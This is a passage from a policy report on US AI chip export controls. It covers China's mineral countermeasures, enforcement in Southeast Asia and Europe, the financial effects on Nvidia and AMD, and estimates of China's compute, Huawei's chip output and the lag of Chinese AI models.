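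Official testing bodies have, however, published a list of approved products. In May 2026 they certified nine Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910, for three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*. Government agencies and centrally owned companies use the list as a purchasing catalogue. Cambricon, a prominent Chinese chip designer, is not on it, but may not have failed the test, because companies choose whether to submit their chips.

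A larger plan was still a draft in June 2026. Under it, China would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres and buy at least 80 per cent of the technology from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

### Minerals as a counterweight

China controls mineral exports mostly through published law, made under its Export Control Law and a 2024 regulation on dual-use goods. In December 2024, the Commerce Ministry responded to new American chip controls with Announcement 46. Its second clause bars exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States "in principle", and requires stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The ministry suspended that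 clause in November 2025 as part of a trade truce, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, who points out that the ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

China has also required licences since 4 April 2025 to export seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, coatings and electronics, according to a table of Chinese announcements by the law firm Pillsbury. The effects are easiest to see in yttrium, which protects turbine blades from heat. UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide have fallen to about two-fifths of their 2023–24 average. Japan received 4,000 kilograms in September 2026, compared with 51,000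 a year earlier, and the European price is about 125 times the Chinese one. European manufacturers have also waited longer for licences, according to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*.

China's Ministry of Commerce went much further on 9 October 2025. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) requires foreign companies to get a Chinese permit before sending certain magnets, parts containing them, or sputtering targets from one foreign country to another. Sputtering targets are the pieces of metal from which chip factories deposit thin films. The rule applies if listed Chinese rare earths make up 0.1 per cent or more of an item's value, so a $5,000 motor containing $5 worth would need a permit. Officials would normally refuse permits for military uses, and would decide case by case on chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and on AI research with potential military uses.

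White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* (2025) describes the new Chinese rules as the country's first use of export controls on trade between other countries. The rules resemble the American foreign direct product rule, but whether they apply depends mainly on what a product contains, not on the tools that made it. They also extend restrictions to firms at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies, as BIS had done ten days earlier.

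The duty on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but on 7 November the ministry suspended it and five related announcements for a year, according to CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides* (2026). The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports an extension until 10 January 2027. CTILS still advises companies to manage their supply chains as the notices require, because the ministry has not repealed them.

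| Chinese measure | Date | Form | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on buying the H20, then the H200 | From about August 2025 | Reported instructions | Small imports of the H200 allowed |
| Only domestic AI chips in state-funded data centres | Autumn 2025 | Reported guidance | No withdrawal reported |
| List of nine certified domestic AI chips | May 2026 | Published list | Valid for three years |
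| 80 per cent domestic technology in a national network | June 2026 | Reported draft | No final text reported |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | Published law | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | Published law | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | Published law | In force |
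| Permits for foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Published law | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, and its mineral controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. The controls did not prevent the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, which BIS announced days before a summit in Shenzhen. The ministry threatened "countermeasures" the day after the announcement, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but a week later it extended the mineral suspension.

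Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing should negotiate with Trump's team and hold off on reimposing rare-earth controls. But the truce expires in January, so China could reimpose the controls within weeks if Congress passes the chip bills this month. Buyers could not replace the supply quickly. Lynas Rare Earths, for example, does not plan to produce yttrium in Malaysia until 2028.

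### Malaysia

Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export, tranship or carry American AI chips through the country, adding to its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Chips that stay in Johor do not need the permit, even if a Chinese tenant uses them. Data centres do not have to name their users. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

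The permit requirement also does not cover chips that left Malaysia before July 2025, which may matter in the case of Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any had left the country.

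Johari also announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and chip imports. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a warning that nobody can work out the number of chips at a site from its power use alone. Power use could still reveal a large shortfall. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 50,000 missing chips would leave 70 megawatts unused. That is roughly the number of chips Nvidia had not catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. A thousand missing chips would change the consumption of a 100-megawatt site by only 1.4 per cent.

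Malaysia's government expects to put a data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, and until then it has little information to work with. *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Johari's ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers in late November, less than three months before some of those operators must hold an American licence. Most operators have promised their clients confidentiality, and those that only rent out space and power may not know who uses the chips.

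The Malaysian government acted faster on the seven companies that BIS blacklisted on 23 November. Its investment agency is advising data centres not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. This is only advice, but it goes further than the Entity List, which does not stop a Malaysian landlord from renting floor space to a listed company.

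### Singapore

Singapore's government does not consider itself legally obliged to enforce controls that another country imposes alone. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows lists that groups of countries agree on, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. Police therefore cannot charge a trader just for breaking an American chip rule, so they rely on laws against fraud and false declarations. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about where the machines would end up.

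That month police and customs also began investigating Megaspeed over possible false declarations when buying servers. They gave Alice Huang, the former executive at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, a stern warning for knowingly giving police inaccurate information, and barred her from returning to Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore sought help from American agencies and Super Micro, which it believes was involved in the transactions, but the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said Super Micro had provided very little, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

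Singapore's approach works best against traders who lie to honest suppliers. If a supplier knows where its servers are going, the buyer has not defrauded it, and if the servers never enter Singapore, there may be no false import declaration to prosecute.

After the November 2026 rule, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* reports. His government has also asked Washington how local companies can keep getting chips.

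### Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to its export control list in June 2025, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to supply them. But as of June 2026, sending AI chips to China without permission was not a crime in Taiwan. When the authorities made their first arrests of suspected chip smugglers in May 2026, they could charge them only with document fraud. The Decoder reports that Taiwan was considering a limit based on computing power for all Chinese customers, as part of trade talks with the United States.

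The Netherlands and Japan control exports of chipmaking machines. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export licence list in July 2023. The Dutch government has required licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners, which print through a layer of water, since September 2023. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models that American rules already covered, so ASML applied to the Dutch government for those licences instead of the American government. The MATCH Act would put pressure on both countries to tighten their controls.

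### The European Union and Britain

The EU and Britain have no equivalent of the American control on overseas data centres and do not require cloud companies to verify foreign customers who rent AI chips. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires a licence for listed goods leaving the Union, and an update in November 2025 added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the list. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 also mainly covers listed goods. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked order.

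American rules often apply where other governments have none. An operator in Frankfurt needs the US government's permission to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company, although no German or EU law restricts the rental. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but it does not cover chip controls.

### American supply and local control

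A government that wants Nvidia chips has to accept some American authority over what happens to them on its territory. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion and says it may blacklist the foreign companies involved. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen describes the November rule as a sign of Washington's displeasure with Singapore and argues that the United States is increasingly willing to act alone at its partners' expense. Buying Chinese chips instead is also risky, because BIS has warned companies against using Huawei's.

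Malaysia could lose a lot of investment whether or not it cooperates with Washington. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). American investors contributed about RM60 billion to the national total and Chinese investors about RM38 billion. The larger American share helps to explain why the government is cooperating.

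Malaysia's planned disclosure duty would apply only to chips under American export controls. If the bill keeps that wording, a BIS decision to change its thresholds would also change what Malaysian companies must report, without a vote in Malaysia's parliament. Singapore has not written American controls into its own laws, but it is offering American officials a way to enforce them there. The Netherlands has kept the most control because its own officials decide on licences, but it did so by adopting restrictions close to the American ones.

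China's suspended rare-earth rule would give a second foreign government authority over ASML's exports. In October 2025, ASML was preparing for the rule and lobbying Dutch and American officials for alternatives, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. If the rule took effect, the company could need a Chinese permit to send parts containing Chinese magnets to Taiwan, while still needing a Dutch permit to sell its advanced scanners to China.

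## Effects on chip makers, cloud companies and buyers

Nvidia has lost a good part of its Chinese business because of the controls, but during a boom in which it could sell almost everything its suppliers could make. Its revenue in the year to January 2026 was three and a half times that of two years earlier, although China's share of it had fallen by more than half. Unsold stock hurt AMD more because it is a smaller company. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia may lose both their chips and their tenants while they wait for a licence.

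### What the two companies earn from China

The table gives each company's revenue from China, including Hong Kong. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its figure for 2023 covers February 2023 to January 2024.

| Year | Nvidia | Share of its revenue | AMD | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $5.8 billion (older method) | 21% | $5.2 billion | 22% |
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | 20% | $3.4 billion | 15% |
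| 2024 | $25.0 billion | 19% | $6.2 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $19.7 billion | 9% | $7.8 billion | 22% |
| February to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | 7% | | |

The two columns assign sales to countries differently. AMD uses the customer's billing address. Nvidia did the same until late 2025, when it switched to the location of the customer's headquarters and recalculated earlier years, according to its *Segment Information* (2026). For the quarter to July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia made $2.8 billion in sales to customers billed in China, while the newer method gives $4.0 billion.

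Neither method isolates AI chips that end up in China. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) took $7.9 billion from customers with Chinese headquarters, but licensed H200-generation chips shipped to China brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion must have come from products such as gaming cards, or from Chinese companies buying for customers elsewhere. AMD's figures have the same problem. The company reported about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, or 5 per cent of its Chinese revenue for the year. Most of the rest probably came from ordinary processors.

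### Stock that nobody could buy

The clearest losses are on chips that companies had already made for China. When a company no longer expects to sell its inventory, it writes it down, counting the loss against its profit at once. After the April 2025 letter on the H20, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for supplies it had promised to buy, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2026). The charge was about a tenth of that quarter's revenue.

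Nvidia recovered little of its losses on the H20. Fortune (2025) reported a benefit of $180 million from H20s sold outside China. Sales under the licences Washington granted in August 2025 brought in only about $60 million by the end of the financial year.

AMD took a charge of about $800 million on the MI308, then reversed about $360 million after it received some licences and started shipping, according to its *Form 10-K/A* (2026). The remaining $440 million still cut its 2025 operating profit by about 11 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for Nvidia's much larger charge. AMD also reported that the government had not published any rule requiring the 15 per cent share of sales that officials expected. On the sales above, that share would have been about $59 million from AMD and $9 million from Nvidia, small amounts for such a large legal dispute.

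These write-downs resulted partly from the government giving so little notice. With six months' notice, Nvidia could have sold the H20s in China, but that would have allowed the stockpiling that BIS wants to prevent. An estimate of the controls' total cost would double-count these chips if it included both the write-down and their full price as lost sales.

The H200 has also been a modest disappointment for Nvidia, which wrote off another $0.4 billion on it in the first half of its current financial year. Nvidia also says it has been unable to pass any of the 25 per cent import tariff on to Chinese customers, so the tariff reduces its margin.

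### Do other buyers take the chips?

Supporters of the controls respond to complaints about lost sales by arguing that AI chips are scarce, so a chip that can't be sold to China is sold to someone else. If that is always true, the controls change who gets the chips and cost Nvidia almost nothing.

Nvidia's results mostly support the argument that, when chips are scarce, sales to China take supply from other customers. In August 2025 Nvidia forecast revenue of $54 billion for the next quarter without any H20 sales to China, and said those sales could add as much as $5 billion. It made almost none of them, yet revenue reached $57.0 billion. Jensen Huang said in the results announcement that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). The extra $3 billion does not prove that other customers bought what China would have bought, since they might have spent it anyway. But with its cloud GPUs sold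 out, Nvidia could not have supplied new customers without delaying orders from existing ones.

Nvidia's executive pay plan gives another estimate of the lost sales. The top revenue goal for the year to January 2026 fell automatically by $30 billion, from $190 billion to $160 billion, because of the H20 controls, according to The Energy Mag (2026). Actual revenue was $215.9 billion, so executives would have earned their maximum bonuses under the original goal too. By a rough calculation, Chinese customers would have spent about $27 billion more if they had kept their 19 per cent share of revenue from the year before. Both figures probably overstate the loss, because Nvidia's suppliers could not have made that many extra chips.

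Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200-generation chips in China in the three months to October 2026, about 2 per cent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. Its new Vera Rubin chips brought in nearly $20 billion in their first quarter on sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia has stopped the Chinese shipments but still forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the current quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent, according to Mathur's *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (2026). That 3 per cent is $3.9 billion, which is more than the Chinese sales Nvidia is giving up.

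The effect on other buyers is also small. BIS approved nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $14.5 billion, or about 12 days of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest rate. If none of them went to China, other customers would get their chips a little sooner but would still have to wait.

The scarcity argument is weakest for finished chips. Nvidia wrote off H20s and H200s while customers were waiting for its newer products, so buyers evidently much preferred the new chips. Uncommitted factory capacity is easier to redirect, as long as the company can also get the other parts. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, and the latest increase was mostly for memory.

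The argument also depends on the boom in spending by the largest cloud companies, which now supply 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If they cut that spending, the loss of Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia much more than it does today, and by then many of those customers may have moved to Chinese chips. Nvidia warns investors that it could lose business if developers run popular open models mainly on competitors' hardware.

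### Research budgets

The chip industry often argues that Chinese sales pay for American research, so losing them would weaken the lead that the controls are meant to protect. The idea behind this is sensible, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company sells a hundred thousand or a million. A larger market therefore justifies more design work.

The prediction has not come true for Nvidia so far. Its research and development spending was $7.1 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 64 per cent more than a year earlier. This spending fell as a share of revenue, from 9.9 per cent in the year to January 2025 to 7.5 per cent in the first half of the current year, but only because revenue grew even faster.

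Nvidia also has far more money than it spends on research. In the same six months it spent $13.4 billion on research and $39.8 billion on buying back its own shares. If it had needed a few billion dollars more for engineers, it could have bought back fewer shares. AMD, with much thinner profits, also spent $1.3 billion on its own shares in 2025.

Nvidia might have spent more on research if it had kept its Chinese customers, but its accounts cannot show whether it would have. Lack of money is not what limits the company's research, so the industry would need to show some other way that losing those customers reduces it.

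### Suppliers without a queue

Most companies that sell to China have no waiting list of customers, and an econometric study found that export controls hurt such suppliers. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues used data on supply relationships to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. They compared these suppliers with other companies before and after the restrictions.

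The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the government had not restricted. The study found no evidence that the suppliers replaced them with new partners at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers' share prices fell about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. The suppliers also received less bank lending, became less profitable and employed fewer people.

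The comparison with unaffected companies makes this better evidence than a before-and-after look at one company's sales. The share-price result measures the losses investors expected, and investors can overreact. The study covers many kinds of suppliers, and most of the restrictions came before the current rush for AI chips, so it is of little use for judging Nvidia in 2026. It is a better guide to makers of ordinary chips and factory equipment, who may not be able to replace lost Chinese orders. The Dutch toolmaker ASML could be in that position if Congress passes the MATCH Act.

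The finding about unrestricted customers also matters for the newer rules, because a supplier that cannot be sure who owns a customer, or whom that customer serves, may find it cheaper to drop the customer than to investigate. The November 2026 rule gives companies many more reasons to do so.

### Who does the checking

The rule creates compliance work for companies throughout the supply chain, and those with the most work are often not the richest.

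| Company | Regular work | Main risk to its business |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of chips and servers | Keep records of data centres' customer checks; file monthly reports on exempt sales in the five newly controlled countries | Losing sales to customers that will not answer questions |
| Data-centre operators in South-East Asia | Check tenants and their owners; add up computing power across linked sites | Late chips and departing Chinese tenants |
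| Chip factories and packaging companies | Check each designer's location and its parent's headquarters | Losing orders from designers they cannot clear |
| Designers without approved or authorised status | Apply for approval | Having no chips to sell until they get a licence or approval |

National Law Review advises sellers to check how a data centre uses its chips at the time of sale and to look for changes after delivery. The rule is difficult for factories and packaging companies because it treats location and ownership separately. A design office can fail because it is in Singapore, even if its parent is German, or because its parent is Singaporean, even if the office is in Germany. In either case, the factory can no longer rely on the chip's low transistor count.

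Nvidia can easily afford this compliance work, since it spends only 1.4 per cent of its revenue on all selling and administration. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company has created the post of chief compliance officer, will have a vice president for national security risk assessments, and plans to check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia supports a law that would give BIS explicit authority for the new rule. In July it said that the proposal to regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard.

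Compliance costs more per chip for a small operator, because one compliance officer costs about as much for a small site as for a large one. At an assumed $100,000 a year, the officer costs $143 a chip for an operator with 700 chips and $2 a chip for one with 50,000. Even $143 is small compared with the price of a chip.

Waiting for a licence costs much more. Suppose a Malaysian operator plans to rent out 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour per chip. If BIS takes 90 days to decide on the licence, the operator loses up to $4.3 million in rent, or 43 years of that officer's salary. It may save some money by paying for the chips later, but it must still pay for its building, power contract and loans. An American cloud company operating in Malaysia would not have to wait.

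Losing a tenant can be even worse. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business, far more than any plausible bill for paperwork. Demand for computing power is strong, so some operators will find other tenants, but that takes time in a country like Malaysia, where Chinese customers use about half of data-centre capacity. Newer cloud companies already have trouble borrowing on good terms, according to Nvidia's filings, and lenders will worry about one that has just lost its biggest customer.

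Morrison Foerster suggests keeping the chips for Chinese customers separate. Cloud companies make money by moving work to whichever chips are free, so an operator that splits its chips this way will have more of them idle than one with a single pool. The firm sees the 12 million TPP limit, and the way BIS adds up computing power across sites, as key issues for companies to raise in their comments on the rule.

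## Effects on China's AI and on security

American officials expect the controls to work in stages. Fewer American chips should leave China with less compute, less compute should weaken or delay its AI models, and weaker models should make its armed forces and spies less capable than they would otherwise be. There is good evidence that China is short of compute. It is harder to show how far the shortage has held back its models, because Chinese developers also learn from American ones. The effect on China's armed forces is mostly inferred.

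### How much compute China has

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use, so analysts add up estimates of legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. In April 2026 an analyst at ChinaTalk used this method and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague started from demand instead and estimated that all the chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and other AI services in China need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. After allowing for idle time, adding 128,000 for training and assuming that only a fifth of the country's chips are working at any moment, the colleague arrived at 2.8 million. The close match is limited evidence that either estimate is right, because the second depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be working. The same method gives 5.6 million if that share is 10 per cent and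 1.9 million if it is 30 per cent.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, published a higher estimate in October. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the think tank forecast a total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, and 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. American-designed chips would supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. The forecast predates the November rule on overseas data centres. If that rule froze rentals at 1 million, the 2027 total would be 7 million. If it ended them, the total would be 6 million, still about 30 per cent more than in 2026.

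American compute is many times larger than China's. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All other owners, including American firms such as xAI, held the remaining 29 per cent, so China's share of the traceable compute must be well below that. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, five times the think tank's figure for China's total compute.

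The controls did not create all of this gap. American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Chinese companies might not have spent as much even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

According to the same Epoch AI page, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China, and in November 2026 it had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the site could use, and estimated the chips from Huawei's sales. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

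Those chips equal about 81,000 H100s and use 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with about 1.4 for an H100 with cooling included. China has the electricity to run less efficient chips but lacks the chips. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while Colossus 2 already has roughly 1.2 million.

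A comparison of two sites leaves out China's other clusters, including those with Nvidia chips. But the size of the largest sites matters a great deal for training, because training needs fast links between chips.

### What limits Huawei

Huawei produced about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The newest model, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. Huawei's 2026 output would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output by the same measure. At the high end of Epoch AI's range, the share is 6 per cent.

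High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck, as the estimated sources for the 2026 chips show.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

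About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of it before the American control on memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The control therefore took two years to begin limiting production.

Factory yield, the share of dies that work, is also low. In September 2026 CNAS put the yield of SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, at 26 per cent for 7-nanometre chips, against 90 per cent at TSMC, according to Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Engineers often use this approximation:

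yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

If the 26 per cent yield applies to a die of 665 square millimetres, the size used in the Ascend 910C, the same factory would get a yield of about 44 per cent from a die of 400 square millimetres. Huawei switched to dies of about that size for the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The smaller dies leave less room for arithmetic circuits on each chip.

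More Chinese memory will not by itself close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and would get 2.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte, so its output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. For 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's memory advantage would fall to 11 times as Chinese memory makers catch up, but that its newer chips would get 9 times as much computation from each gigabyte. Nvidia's output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

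These forecasts depend on guesses about how fast Chinese factories will expand. In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, over ten times the 2028 forecast. The Institute for Progress, arguing against H200 sales, wrote that Huawei did not plan a chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Huawei has since said that its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The launch date does not indicate how many chips Huawei can make, but the change shows that planned dates are a poor basis for policy.

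Peak arithmetic speed also understates how well Huawei's chips run trained models, which depends partly on memory speed. The 950DT reads 4 trillion bytes a second from memory, more than Nvidia's H100. At a likely price of about $20,000, half that of Nvidia's B300, it would match the B300's memory speed per dollar.

### How far behind the models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model that led the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, matched the closed models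 of six to seven months earlier.

The gap looks much smaller on other measures. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one in March by 1,503 points to 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. A lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. Stanford also gave the lead as 2.7 per cent, but that figure means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. In July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see.

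| Date | Measure | Best Chinese model compared with best American |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months behind on average |
| March 2026 | Arena votes on text | 39 points behind |
| Spring 2026 | Nine benchmarks run by the US government | About 8 months behind |
| July 2026 | Arena votes on front-end coding | Ahead |
| October 2026 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months behind |
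| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 47 points against 65 |

Arena records which answers people like, and people can like a model that fails at hard tasks. Tests with right and wrong answers fairly consistently show a gap of six to eight months. The November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which says the gap may grow to nine months. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese models' scores, so the 18-point difference does not prove a sudden change.

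Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which adds about two months to the lead to account for this difference.

### Chip shortages at Chinese developers

The chip shortage first became apparent when Chinese AI companies tried to serve customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections in mid-2025, and reports that Moonshot admitted its new Kimi K2 model was extremely slow. Releasing the model's weights helped, because foreign companies with better chips could run it for users Moonshot could not serve.

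DeepSeek delayed a model in August 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, which officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported.

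Running a model is easier than training one, because a fault interrupts only a few requests, whereas a training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for weeks. Claims about training on Chinese chips are also harder to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines several, including the food delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors.

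The November 2026 rule has added to the difficulties of companies that rent computing abroad. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, people familiar with the company told Reuters. According to their account in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Kimi K4 would arrive around mid-2027, and capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Its rival Z.AI has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters.

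Unnamed insiders made these predictions about a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot also has a reason to exaggerate if it hopes for a licence, although its sources told Reuters things that a company raising money would rather keep private.

### Learning from American models

Z.AI was also delayed because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

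Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation hurts post-training, the stage that refines an existing model, and so slows smaller releases first. Losing rented chips hurts the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

The Institute for Progress has tried to separate the effects of compute and distillation. According to ChinaTalk, it starts from an estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses experiments such as DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap.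 The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch AI observes.

This is the nearest thing to a causal estimate published so far, but it comes from a model of how compute produces capability, and no group of companies escaped the controls to serve as a comparison. It also estimates the effect of compute, while the controls explain only part of the difference in compute. A simple version of the calculation shows why that matters. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts equally:

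lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Suppose Chinese developers would have had twice as much compute without the controls. The compute ratio would then be 8 and the lead before distillation would be 9.75 months, so the controls would account for 3.25 of the 13 months. If distillation still closed half of any lead, the visible effect of the controls would be only about 1.6 months. Both figures would double if Chinese developers would have had four times as much compute.

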